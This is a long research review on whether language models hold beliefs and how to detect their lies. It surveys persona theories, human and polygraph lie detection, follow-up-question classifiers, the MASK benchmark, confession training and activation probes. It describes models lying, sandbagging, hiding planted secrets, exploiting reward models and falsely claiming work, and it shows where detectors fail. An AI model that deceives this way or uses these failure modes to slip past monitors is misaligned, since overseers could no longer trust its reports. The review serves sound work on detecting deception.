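A model can write as a climate scientist and then as someone who thinks climate change is a hoax. Even if its activations contain something like beliefs, we need to know whether they belong to the model or to the character it is playing. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that the model has no beliefs of its own and only plays characters that have them. They call this "role-play all the way down", meaning that the helpful assistant is also a character and the model has no true voice behind the characters.

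Their best example is the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and tries to guess it. The chatbot answers yes or no each time and finally names an object that fits all its answers. But if the user has it generate the last reply again, it may name a different object that fits just as well. It was never hiding an object, although it talked as if it were. (A model that writes a chain of thought could record an object there, and then it would have something to hide.)

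Generating a reply repeatedly also helps to distinguish kinds of false statements. The answers will vary widely if the model is making something up, but will stay much the same if it is playing an honest character and has learned something false. A deceptive character's answers may also be stable, but they should change with the listener. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a dishonest car dealer who misleads one buyer about a car's age and another about its mileage, depending on what each already knows. A researcher could expose the dealer by playing both buyers.

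Shanahan and colleagues were writing about models that had not been post-trained, and warned that the distinction between a model and its characters might break down after post-training. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic propose that post-training selects and refines one character, which they call the Assistant. They consider it risky to attribute beliefs to the model itself but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, just as readers attribute beliefs to characters in a novel.

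Training a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people, but this doesn't happen if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain this by suggesting that training raises the probability of the sort of character who would have written the reply. Someone who inserts security flaws unasked is probably malicious, while someone who does so on request is just following instructions.

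They leave open whether anything besides the Assistant has goals. The model might be a neutral engine that runs the Assistant character, or it might have goals of its own and play the Assistant to serve them. If it has its own goals, the Assistant's beliefs would be a poor guide to what the whole system would do.

### A murderer's confession

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a crime story narrated by the killer. The model writes, "I buried her under the apple tree, and I have never told anyone." The user then asks the assistant whether it has any secrets, and it replies that it has none.

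If everything is role-play, the two statements don't conflict, because they belong to different characters and neither is the model's own. On the persona account they don't conflict either, but the second carries more weight because the killer exists only in the story, while the Assistant will go on to answer other questions and other users. One can also check whether the Assistant's denial is false, since the developer might have given it confidential instructions or researchers might have trained it to hide a fact.

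von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, define lying relative to the assistant's "default belief", which is the answer it gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie. A statement that contradicts this is a lie, even if it suits the character the model is playing. They chose this definition for safety reasons, because a user who hears from a conspiracy theorist persona that the Moon landing was faked is exposed to the same falsehood either way. Applied to the crime story, however, it would make the confession a lie, although the user asked for fiction and nobody was deceived.

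A model's activations offer some evidence on whether it keeps the assistant's view while speaking as someone else. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the activations of Google's Gemma 3 that separated true from false answers. They then gave the model a conversation in which an AI comes to claim that it is conscious. By the end, answers on that topic had switched between the true and false sides, with "yes" to having conscious experiences now on the true side, while answers about basic science hardly moved. When the script had two AIs arguing about whether they were conscious, the representations flipped with each change of speaker. The representations changed much less after a science fiction story.

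This suggests that the form of the request matters in the murderer example. If the model tells a story, its representation of the facts will probably stay close to the assistant's. If a user spends twenty turns interrogating the model while it plays the killer, a probe might eventually classify the confession as true.

Training can also change a model more than a prompt does. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted that light travels through an invisible "aether". On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, training the model on 300 question-and-answer pairs in character raised the score of the figures' false beliefs by only 0.05. The model stood by 14% of these claims when challenged. A more thorough method, which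 also trained the model to describe itself as the character, raised the score by 0.12, and the model stood by 62% of the claims. In a model with the broad misalignment that bad training examples can cause, the score of falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28.

These results make "role-play all the way down" seem too uniform a description, since a persona can change little beyond the model's words or can also change what the model represents as true and what it will defend.

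### Beliefs as the best explanation of behaviour

Some philosophers would say that this search inside the model starts from the wrong idea of belief. Donald Davidson argued that to understand a speaker whose language we don't know, we would have to assume she is mostly right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, and work out her beliefs and the meanings of her words together. Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires. On this interpretivist view, to have a belief is to speak and act in a pattern that the belief explains best.

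For an interpretivist, a system can have a belief without containing an inner sentence that matches it. In Dennett's example, the designer of one chess program complained that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. This was a useful description of how the rival played, but no line of its code corresponded to that thought. A probe could therefore fail to find a belief that a model has in the only sense interpretivists recognise.

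People seem to attribute beliefs in roughly this way. In an experiment in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024), participants revised their judgements about what an agent believed as they saw more of its actions.

Interpretivism also gives the sceptic an answer, because a speaker's words can conflict with the rest of its behaviour. Suppose an assistant tells the programmer that it checked the file, but the log it writes for another program doesn't list that file among those it has read. Suppose also that it makes this false claim only when the truth would mean redoing the work. The best explanation would be that it believes it didn't check the file and wants the programmer to think it did. By the same reasoning, the storyteller doesn't believe it has killed anyone, since the confession affects nothing it does outside the story.

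Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief require no inner representation. Their reason for looking inside the model is practical, since a model's behaviour gives much less evidence of belief than a person's does. An economist can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but it is unclear whether a model would care about winning. This objection to relying on behaviour has weakened since 2024, because assistants now work on tasks for hours and researchers can rerun them in thousands of slightly different situations.

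The two approaches lead to different conclusions when a probe and the model's behaviour disagree. If a model acts in every situation as though it had read the file, but a probe indicates that it represents the file as unread, an interpretivist will conclude that the probe is measuring something other than belief. Someone who thinks beliefs are inner representations will worry that the model is concealing a belief that would show in a situation that has not come up yet.

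## Detecting lies from what a speaker says

When a language model writes "I checked the file", the user usually has little to go on except the sentence itself. People judging each other's statements are often in the same position, and they detect lies only slightly better than chance. Investigators do better when they ask questions that liars and truth-tellers tend to answer differently. Researchers have tried similar questions on language models, with mixed results.

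### How well people spot lies

In a typical experiment, people lie or tell the truth on video, and strangers judge which statements are lies. Usually half the statements are lies, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents, in which 24,483 judges assessed 4,435 speakers. It excluded studies in which the judges had special training, equipment such as a polygraph, or previous acquaintance with the speaker. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time. They classified 61% of truths correctly but only 47% of lies, because they were inclined to believe people.

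At these rates, an accusation of lying is weak evidence that the speaker lied. The judges mistook 39% of truths for lies, so about 55% of their accusations would be correct if half of all statements were lies, and only about 12% if one statement in ten were a lie.

Across 108 studies with 16,537 people, confidence in judging whether someone was lying had no significant relation to accuracy, and police officers, detectives and judges did no better than students. One likely reason confidence is a poor guide is that people rarely find out whether they were right, so nothing corrects it. Another is that people in many countries expect liars to fidget and avoid eye contact, so a speaker who does this can make them feel certain, whether or not the behavior is related to lying. Bond and DePaulo also found that people look more deceptive when they badly want to be believed, which puts honest people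 with a lot at stake at a disadvantage.

Most of the signs that people look for are weak or useless. *Cues to Deception* (DePaulo et al., 2003) collected 1,338 estimates of how 158 cues differ between liars and truth-tellers. Liars were somewhat tenser and less forthcoming, and their stories were less compelling and had fewer ordinary imperfections, but many behaviours had little or no link to lying. *Lessons From Pinocchio* (Luke, 2019) used simulations to show that small studies and selective publication could have greatly inflated many of the published effects, so even the stronger cues may be weaker than they appear.

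Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, concluded that people fail to detect lies mainly because the cues are weak, rather than because they rely on the wrong ones. Increasing the differences between how liars and truth-tellers behave therefore helps more than teaching people what to look for.

### Details that someone could check

The content of a statement is more informative than the speaker's manner. A truthful account of an evening out may name a companion or mention a card payment, while a liar has reason to prefer details that nobody can check. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reports that truthful and deceptive accounts differ in checkable detail by 0.49 standard deviations. The paper's formula for converting a difference *g* into accuracy is Φ(*g*/2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard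 normal distribution below *x*. By this formula, a judge who relied on checkable detail alone would be right 59.7% of the time.

People who score statements by hand for several signs at once reach about 70% accuracy. Loconte and colleagues also reviewed 25 years of attempts to automate lie detection and found an average accuracy of 74.4% across 3,653 classifiers. More advanced techniques have hardly raised accuracy. Large language models, which researchers mostly just prompted for a verdict, did slightly worse than simple statistical models.

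Some of that 74.4% may reflect something other than lying. In the most reused collection of texts, the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid crowd workers, so a classifier could succeed by telling the two groups of writers apart. Only 12% of the reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify.

Checkable detail is probably a worse sign of honesty in a language model than in a person. A model was trained on many bug reports and can produce a file name and a line number as easily as a vague assurance. The detail is still useful, but only if the programmer opens the file and checks that line.

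### Questions that make lying harder

Interviewers can create differences between liars and truth-tellers. One way is to add mental load, for example by asking a suspect to tell his story backwards. A liar already has to invent a story, keep it consistent and watch whether the interviewer believes him, so he has less attention to spare than someone who is remembering. Loconte and colleagues cite an accuracy of 71% for interviews of this kind, compared with 56% for standard ones.

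Interviewers can also ask questions that a liar won't have prepared for. Two people who falsely claim to have had lunch together will probably have agreed on what they ate, but not on who sat nearer the door, so they have to guess if they answer separately.

In a third approach, the interviewer holds back evidence. Suppose a camera filmed a suspect entering a shop. If the interviewer shows him the footage at once, he can make up an innocent reason for being there. If she first asks where he went that afternoon, an innocent man will probably mention the shop, while a guilty one may leave it out and contradict the footage.

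Adding mental load helps expose lies because a person's mental effort is limited, and that limit applies only loosely to a model. The whole conversation stays in the model's input, so it doesn't have to keep its lie in memory, and it has no nervousness to hide. But it can do only so much computation before each token, so a complicated lie may be harder to produce without room to plan. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan et al., 2023) found that GPT-3.5 lied considerably more often when the prompt had it think the lie through in writing first. Making a model answer immediately may therefore be the nearest equivalent to making a suspect tell his story backwards.

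Unexpected questions can expose liars partly because inventing an answer on the spot is hard, and partly because separated liars can't confer. Researchers can also question two copies of a model separately, but the copies have had the same training and may well invent the same plausible detail. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between two people.

Holding back evidence works because the speaker doesn't know what evidence the interviewer has, so it should work on a model regardless of how much effort the model can make. A programmer with a log of an assistant's commands can ask it which files it read without first mentioning the log. An answer that contradicts the log is false, but it may not be a lie, especially if the commands are no longer in the model's input and the model had to guess.

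### A small model as a judge of people

Language models can also detect lies. In 2026 the blogger philosophybear tested this on a public collection of videos in which 80 people talked about someone they liked and someone they disliked. Each speaker described both people truthfully, then pretended to dislike the one they liked and to like the one they disliked. The test used 318 statements because one pair was faulty.

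Ministral-3-8B, a small model without post-training, processed the transcripts. For each one, philosophybear averaged the activations in a middle layer to get 4,096 numbers, and used these to train one classifier on the positive statements and another on the negative ones. On speakers they hadn't been trained on, the classifiers were right about 238 statements, or 74.8%. Human observers who had watched the videos were right 51.8% of the time. The activations here came from a model reading someone else's words, whereas some lie detectors use the activations of the model that is lying.

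The comparison makes the classifiers look better than they are, because each had learned from about 140 labelled examples of the same kind of statement, while the observers presumably had no such practice. The sample is also very small for a classifier with 4,096 inputs, and 40 of the 159 truthful statements were misclassified as lies. Counting words alone gave 67.3%, which suggests the task was unusually easy.

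The classifiers also don't seem to detect lying itself. One trained on the positive statements did worse than chance on the negative ones, and vice versa. philosophybear thinks they respond to how the speaker really feels, because someone who only pretends to like a person describes that person a little less warmly than someone who means it. If so, the classifiers couldn't tell whether someone who claims to have checked a file really did.

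Given two statements by the same speaker, one of them a lie, classifiers trained on a small model's activations picked the lie 87.4% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, a far larger model that had to answer in words, did so 69.2% of the time. The classifiers also had labelled examples to learn from, which GPT-5.6 Sol did not. Still, the small model's activations carried information about the speakers that the large model did not put into its answers.

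### Unrelated questions after a suspected lie

In 2023 Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed a way to catch a lying model using only its answers. They counted a false answer as a lie if the model answered the same question correctly under an ordinary prompt. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a conversation that ends with a suspected lie, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in London."
2. Add one yes-or-no question from a fixed list of 48 and record the answer. About half of the questions concern lying ("Is it ever wrong to lie?"), ten are factual, and the rest have no right answer, such as a request to choose randomly between yes and no.
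3. Delete the question and its answer, return to the point just after the suspected lie, and ask the next question. Repeat this until the list is finished.
4. Feed the 48 answers into a logistic regression. It gives each answer a weight, adds the weights up to a score *z*, and turns that into a probability of lying, 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)).

The classifier was trained on lies and honest answers from GPT-3.5, which had been prompted either to lie or to be honest. Its AUC is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen truth, and guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was above 0.99 on new topics and between 0.94 and 1 on versions of GPT-3 trained to lie. It fell to 0.76 for role-plays in which a lie would help the model reach a goal, such as selling a phone with a poor battery. When a model agreed with a user's wrong answer, the AUC was only 0.42, but it rose to 0.74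 when the classifier used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the answers themselves.

Even the questions without a right answer were useful, probably because the classifier detects a continuing tendency to lie. Its score correlated strongly with how often the model lied in later answers. It also classified the model as lying when the model had been told to lie but hadn't yet answered anything. The score stayed low when the researchers replaced an honest model's correct answer with a false one, so the classifier can miss a model that lies once and is honest afterwards.

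The method has worked poorly on models trained to keep a secret. In 2026, Cooney tested a version with 50 questions, retraining the classifier for each model. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers recognized as honest) was 0.85 for models prompted to lie but 0.50, the same as guessing, for models trained to conceal something.

Training isn't the whole explanation, because accuracy was also close to 0.50 when an ordinary model was only told to hide that it knew the user's gender. The reason for the failure remains unclear. Pacchiardi and colleagues had found an AUC of 0.98 for models told to lie about a single topic, which is evidence against the explanation that a model with one narrow secret has no general tendency to lie for the questions to detect.

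### The same fact with and without pressure

A simpler approach is to ask about the same fact both neutrally and in a situation that rewards a false answer. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) did this with about 1,500 examples in *The MASK Benchmark*. One concerns the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The researchers might ask the model to write a press statement for a politician who claims to have almost ended poverty. In a separate conversation, they ask for the rate three times without any pressure. For yes-or-no facts, they add two related questions. If the neutral answers disagree, they conclude that the model has no belief on the matter.

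Another model then extracts the figure from each reply. The statement under pressure counts as a lie if it differs from the belief, and the belief counts as inaccurate if it differs from the true figure. If a model's belief is always 9%, and it puts 9% in the press statement, it is honest even though the figure is wrong. Many earlier tests of "honesty" would have given this model a lower score because they only measured whether answers were true.

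The pressure includes requests to make up statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, and stand by an earlier false claim, according to the summary in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025). Among the models in the original test, which are now old, Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. The test also showed that models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

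MASK has two main weaknesses. It assumes that the situation creates an intention to mislead and doesn't test for one, so it can count a model as lying when the model is writing what it thinks a politician's opinion is. It also takes the belief and the statement from separate conversations, so it shows that the model can give the right answer, but not that the right answer was available to the model when it wrote the false one.

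Ren and colleagues partly addressed this by asking GPT-4o a follow-up question in the same conversation, designed to take it out of the role it had been playing. Its answer about whether it had lied matched the benchmark's classification in 83.6% of cases. By contrast, GPT-3.5 had never admitted a lie when Pacchiardi and colleagues simply asked, "Did you just lie?"

### Training a model to confess

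How well a model identifies false answers seems to depend heavily on how it is asked. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied two Qwen3 models that often give false answers on politically censored topics but sometimes answer correctly. When the researchers attributed an answer to another model, the Qwen models judged its accuracy almost as well as an uncensored model did. When they presented the same answers as the model's own, the larger model did fairly well but flagged more true answers as false. The smaller model confessed to answering falsely more often when its answer was true than when it was false. So a model may be able to recognise a falsehood without reliably reporting whether it has told one.

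Developers have tried to train models to report their own behavior more honestly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a "confession" after its answer. The confession lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and mentions any doubts. In training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated.

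In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, though the counts are wrong, and then admits in its confession that it didn't follow the instruction. Anyone can check this confession by counting the words, and the model could have written it just by rereading its answer.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, so if the model had misbehaved in a fifth of them, for example, it would have failed to admit 22% of its misbehaviour. OpenAI says that almost all the missing confessions came from real confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake and so couldn't confess to it.

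OpenAI also trained the model against a weak judge that it could fool. The model's answers got worse as it learned to exploit the judge, but its confessions became more accurate, perhaps because it is easier to describe what happened than to invent a consistent story. The result is encouraging, but the experiments were small, and a model with more practice at inventing such stories might behave differently.

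Later work has separated the confessing part from the rest of the model. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts an honest persona into a small set of extra parameters that are switched off during the model's normal work, so that training the persona can't make that work worse. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) also trains an add-on, which reports behaviours that researchers have planted in a model. Its average success rate across eight settings was 0.66, compared with 0.39 for an earlier method.

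Without such training, models tend to describe themselves too favourably. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' predictions of how they would behave in a described situation barely correlated with what they did (0.04), and they understated their harmful behaviour. When the researchers asked about AI assistants in general, most of the understatement disappeared and the predictions improved slightly. This is a little like a person who will discuss a fault in others but not in himself, though a model may simply have learned a flattering stock description of itself.

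### Confessing to whatever the question suggests

An admission can also be false. Some people confess to end an interrogation even though they know they are innocent. Other innocent people begin to doubt their memory under questioning and come to believe the accusation. Investigators may also mention details of the crime, which then appear in the confession and make it look genuine.

A model can confess falsely because it has learned to give agreeable answers and an accusation suggests one, even though it has no interrogation to escape. Cooney asked Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary model with no planted secret, 22 yes-or-no questions about its goals and training. It made four false confessions. In one, it answered "yes" when asked whether it had a hidden objective, though it answered "no" when asked about a secret objective.

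A second version of the model wasn't much more reliable. This one did have a planted objective, since researchers had trained it to exploit the biases of reward models. It denied this but said it had a secret objective to take over the world, which nobody had given it. Someone checking only whether the model would admit to something bad would have counted this false confession as a success.

False confessions may be becoming rarer. When asked about four specific faults, such as inventing citations, Llama 3.3 confessed 17.5% to 20% of the time, although it had not been trained to have any of them. Two newer Qwen models confessed 0% to 2.5% of the time. But training a model to confess could raise the rate again if it teaches the model that accusations are usually justified.

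Detail doesn't necessarily make a confession more reliable. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a control model that had learned from a harmless teacher. When asked about its goals, it confessed in specific, sinister-sounding terms to maximising engagement and collecting data. The question had largely determined these details, and they matched no fault that anyone had planted. Similarly, a programmer who asks, "Did you skip the file because it was too long?" may get a "yes" even if the assistant didn't skip the file, or skipped it for another reason. It would be better to ask what the assistant did with the file and compare the answer with the log.

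### Asking again from the same point

Unlike Jung's subjects, a model doesn't remember earlier rounds of questioning, so researchers can start again from the same point as often as they like. Pacchiardi and colleagues' method depends on this. Casademunt and colleagues, in what they call an interrogation setting, sampled ten answers to each question and accepted a fact if the model stated it correctly more often than it contradicted it.

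Asking a model the same question repeatedly measures how often it gives an answer, not whether the answer is true. If a hundred copies all answer "I checked the file", their answers aren't independent evidence, because the copies share whatever made the first one say it. It is more informative to change one detail at a time, either in the question ("secret" instead of "hidden") or in the log of what the model did. If the answer changes with the wording but not with the log, it isn't a report of what happened.

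Researchers can also accuse a model of faults they know it doesn't have, to test how reliable its confessions are. Suppose one model in ten has a certain fault, and models with the fault admit it 90% of the time. If models without the fault also confess 20% of the time, as Llama 3.3 did in some of Cooney's tests, only one confession in three is true. If they confess 2.5% of the time instead, four in five confessions are true.

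None of this helps much if a model has learned to deny one fact however it is asked. Cooney's model organisms that kept the user's gender secret told the user they had no such information, but wrote in their reasoning that they knew it and used it to choose the right grammatical endings in a French translation. The translation revealed the secret because the request wasn't about gender.

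## Detecting lies from measurements of the body and of activations

A polygraph records a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while he answers questions, and an examiner infers from the recording whether he is lying. Similarly, researchers train probes to recognise lies from a language model's activations. When a programmer's assistant writes "I checked the file", a probe could give the programmer a score indicating whether the sentence is a lie. Decades of polygraph research show how such a score can mislead, and researchers have found several of the same problems with probes.

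### What a polygraph examiner compares

No bodily response is known to occur only when people lie, so a polygraph examiner has to compare a person's responses to different questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review for the US government, describes three ways to do this. In the oldest, the examiner compares the response to a question about the crime, such as "Did you rob the bank on Friday?", with the response to a harmless one, such as "Is today Monday?". But an innocent suspect may also react more strongly to the question about the robbery.

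The comparison-question test is meant to solve this with comparison questions that worry innocent people too. The examiner might ask, "Have you ever stolen a small object from work?" Most people want to say no but aren't sure that would be true. Examiners assume that an innocent man worries more about this question than about the robbery, which he can truthfully deny, while the robber worries more about the robbery. If the man responds more strongly to the robbery questions than to the comparison questions, the examiner concludes that he may be lying.

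The test works only if the man believes it can detect lies. In an interview beforehand, the examiner explains the questions and may have him lie about something trivial to convince him that the machine can tell. Some of these demonstrations are deceptive. An innocent man who knows that the police suspect him may well fear the robbery question most. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful people can respond like liars if others believe they are guilty or if they belong to a stigmatised group.

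### Looking for recognition

The concealed information test avoids the problem of fear by looking for signs that a suspect recognises details of the crime. In a burglary case, the examiner asks where the burglar got in and lists a front entrance, a kitchen door, a bathroom window, a balcony and a room on the second floor. Someone who wasn't there has no reason to react more to one than to another. He has a one in five chance of reacting most strongly to the right one, and a one in 625 chance of doing so on four such questions in a row.

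The burglar recognises the right answer, and recognition draws his attention and strengthens his bodily response. *Frequent Countermeasure Usage by Narcissistic Examinees in the Concealed Information Test* reports that a meta-analysis of laboratory studies found average effects of 1.55 standard deviations for skin conductance, 1.11 for breathing and 0.89 for heart rate. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* reports that an earlier meta-analysis, covering 80 laboratory studies with 5,198 participants, also found an average effect of 1.55 for skin conductance, rising to 2.1 in mock crimes. According to *Combining Blink, Pupil, and Response Time Measures in a Concealed Knowledge Test*, the tests in that earlier analysis caught an average of 83% of knowledgeable people and wrongly flagged 4% of the others.

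The test can show what someone knows but not how he learned it. A suspect may have read about the balcony in a newspaper or heard about it from a detective. *It's a match!?* (Geven, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues, 2019) discusses a partial remedy. If the press has reported only that the culprit escaped in a car, the examiner can ask whether it was a Citroën, an Opel or a Volkswagen. But the test will miss a culprit who doesn't remember the make. Investigators also need a specific crime with details they have kept secret, so they can't use the test to screen employees for unknown wrongdoing.

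### The National Research Council's verdict

The review rated each study with an "accuracy index", which machine-learning researchers call the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the share of lies caught against the share of truths wrongly flagged, as one lowers the score at which the test calls something a lie. The area under it is 1 for a perfect test. This is the same measure as the AUC of Pacchiardi and colleagues' classifier, so it also equals the share of lie-truth pairs in which the lie has the higher score. If three lies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two truths score 0.6 and 0.2, the lie scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

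The National Research Council found a median of 0.86 across 52 sets of laboratory results, covering 3,099 examinations, and 0.89 across seven sets from real investigations. In the laboratory, the concealed information test did slightly better than the comparison-question test (0.88 against 0.85), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Among studies in which about 10% of truthful people failed the test, the share of liars caught ranged from 43% to 100%.

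The committee concluded that tests about specific incidents can detect lies "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least in people who haven't trained to beat them. It thought its accuracy figures were probably too high. Laboratory subjects had little to lose, and the researchers knew exactly what each subject had done. In real cases, somebody has to establish who lied, often from a confession. A suspect who fails the test may come under pressure and confess, which confirms the result. A liar who passes may never confess, and then the test's error isn't counted. People can also deliberately change every response that the polygraph measures.

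Later reviewers disagree about how far to trust the comparison-question test. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) concludes that the quality of the research had hardly changed since 2003 and that the test's error rate was still unknown. It rejects claims by polygraph supporters that the test is at least 90% accurate. *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021) is more favourable. It analyses 138 datasets, finds no sign of publication bias, and concludes that the test can be accurate and that laboratory results carry over to real cases. But it also describes problems in the profession that make the test less accurate in practice. Both reviews are compatible with the test making many mistakes but still beating unaided human judgement, which is right about 54% of the time.

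### Why most alarms can be false

Even a test much more accurate than the polygraph gives mostly false alarms when lies are rare. Suppose 1% of an assistant's statements are lies, and a detector catches 95% of lies but also flags 5% of truths. Out of 10,000 statements, it catches 95 of the 100 lies and flags 495 of the 9,900 truths, so only 95 of its 590 alarms, about 16%, are real. In general, if a share *r* of statements are lies, and the detector catches a share *c* of lies and flags a share *f* of truths, the share of alarms that are real is *rc* / (*rc* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

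The National Research Council used a similar calculation to argue against polygraph screening at US nuclear laboratories. It imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test with an AUROC of 0.90. With a threshold low enough to catch eight spies, 1,598 loyal employees would also fail. Raising the threshold until only 39 loyal employees failed would let eight spies pass.

A doctor can follow an imperfect screening test with a more accurate one, but the committee noted that no such follow-up exists for the polygraph. Someone can often check an assistant's claim about a file by reading the log of its commands. A detector that sends 590 statements out of 10,000 to a person with the log could therefore be quite useful, even though five out of six of the flagged statements are true. It would be much less useful for finding out whether the model has a hidden goal, because no one can settle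 that by reading a log.

### From activations to a score

A probe is usually a logistic regression, like the one Pacchiardi and colleagues applied to a model's answers, but it reads activations instead. It takes the activations at one token in one layer, a list of numbers *h*, and has a list of weights *w* of the same length and one extra number *b*:

score = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*))

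In a toy example with three activations, if *h* is (2, −1, 0.5), *w* is (1, 0.5, −2) and *b* is 0.3, the total is 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.8 and the score is 0.69. Real probes use thousands of activations.

To find *w* and *b*, researchers collect the language model's activations on statements they have labelled as truths or lies. Training then adjusts *w* and *b* to reduce a penalty, which is −log(score) for each lie and −log(1 − score) for each truth. It doesn't change the language model. Researchers often average the scores of a reply's tokens and flag the reply if the average passes a threshold.

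This line of research grew quickly after *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023). Its classifier used a model's activations to label statements as true or false, and was right for 71% to 83% of them, depending on the model, when half were true. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) compares the 71% with the 53% accuracy from asking the same model directly after showing it five examples. The activations therefore seemed to contain information about truth that was missing from the model's answers. But these classifiers failed on sentences with "not". The researchers also supplied many of the statements, so the model was reading those rather than lying.

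A probe's accuracy also depends on where the falsehood appears. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) trained probes on single statements and tested them on invented conversations, using two models with 8 billion parameters each. The probes worked well when the assistant's last sentence was the false one, but very poorly when some small talk followed it. Ending each conversation with a request to consider whether it contained a lie greatly improved the results. Even a request to count letters helped somewhat, so part of the benefit probably came from giving every conversation the same ending. With several later probes, researchers also ask the model a question after the suspected lie and read the activations at the answer.

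### Training a probe on the intention to deceive

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried to detect the intention to deceive rather than the falsehood. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. The researchers tell a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then have it process the same sentence in both roles, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". They leave out the last five tokens, so the probe learns from activations recorded before the sentence has become true or false. Those activations differ only because of the instruction.

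Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on situations unlike those it was trained on, including a model hiding insider trading and a model deliberately doing badly on a safety test. The probe reached an AUROC above 0.96, and they reported that it caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of truths. Cooney repeated the work and found that the 96% depended on an apparent error in setting the threshold. The released code had used the scores of single tokens instead of the average for each reply. With the correction, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies in a role-playing test. An error of this kind wouldn't affect the AUROC, which doesn't depend on any threshold.

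If 1% of statements were lies, this correction would reduce the share of alarms that are real only from 49% to 43%. The false-alarm rate matters more, and it depends on what else the model is doing. Researchers often set the threshold using ordinary replies to ordinary requests. Natarajan and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which a similar detector reacted to most things other than recalling facts, including writing science fiction. The standard probe in their own work also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

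They tested the standard probe on ten collections of honest and deceptive replies from Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. Its AUROC averaged 0.689, but it ranged from 0.984, where the model had been told to lie, to 0.374, where the model was given a role that pressured it to deny known facts. In the second case, the probe more often than not ranked a truthful reply as more deceptive than a lie.

One example suggests why. The prompt makes the model a Boeing spokesperson who may leave out or play down information, and a customer asks whether the company knew about software problems with the 737 MAX before two crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the probe flags the answer. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe reacted to a conflict between the answer and what the role called for. If so, the error is a little like mistaking an innocent suspect's fear for a sign of guilt.

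They then trained probes with other pairs of instructions, each about a particular kind of deception, such as concealment, exaggeration or lying under pressure. The best single probe raised the average AUROC to only 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each collection raised it to 0.797, but this choice used the test results, which wouldn't be available in practice. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts explained only 2.5%.

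By contrast, a probe trained and tested on the same collection reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations in each case contained something that separated honest from deceptive replies, but it may have varied between collections, and some of it may have had nothing to do with lying.

### Does the model believe what it denies?

A probe can also appear inaccurate because the researchers' labels are wrong. If someone trains a model to say that the sky is green, the model lies only if it still represents the sky as blue. It may instead believe the new claim, or have learned to produce the sentence as a reflex. Cooney examined seven families of model organisms that researchers had used to test lie detectors and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. The researchers who built one family had written that their models "probably don't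 conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming).

This is why Cooney built model organisms and checked what they believed. For example, models trained to do badly at mathematics in English also reasoned about underperforming when given new kinds of maths questions, such as a hedge fund's interview puzzle. They did so on 94% of these questions.

Cooney tested several detectors on them, including a new probe called Did-You-Lie. After a suspected lie, the researchers ask the model whether it lied in its last message and read the activations at its "yes" or "no". They train the probe on models told to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it, so the probe has to learn something other than which word the model says.

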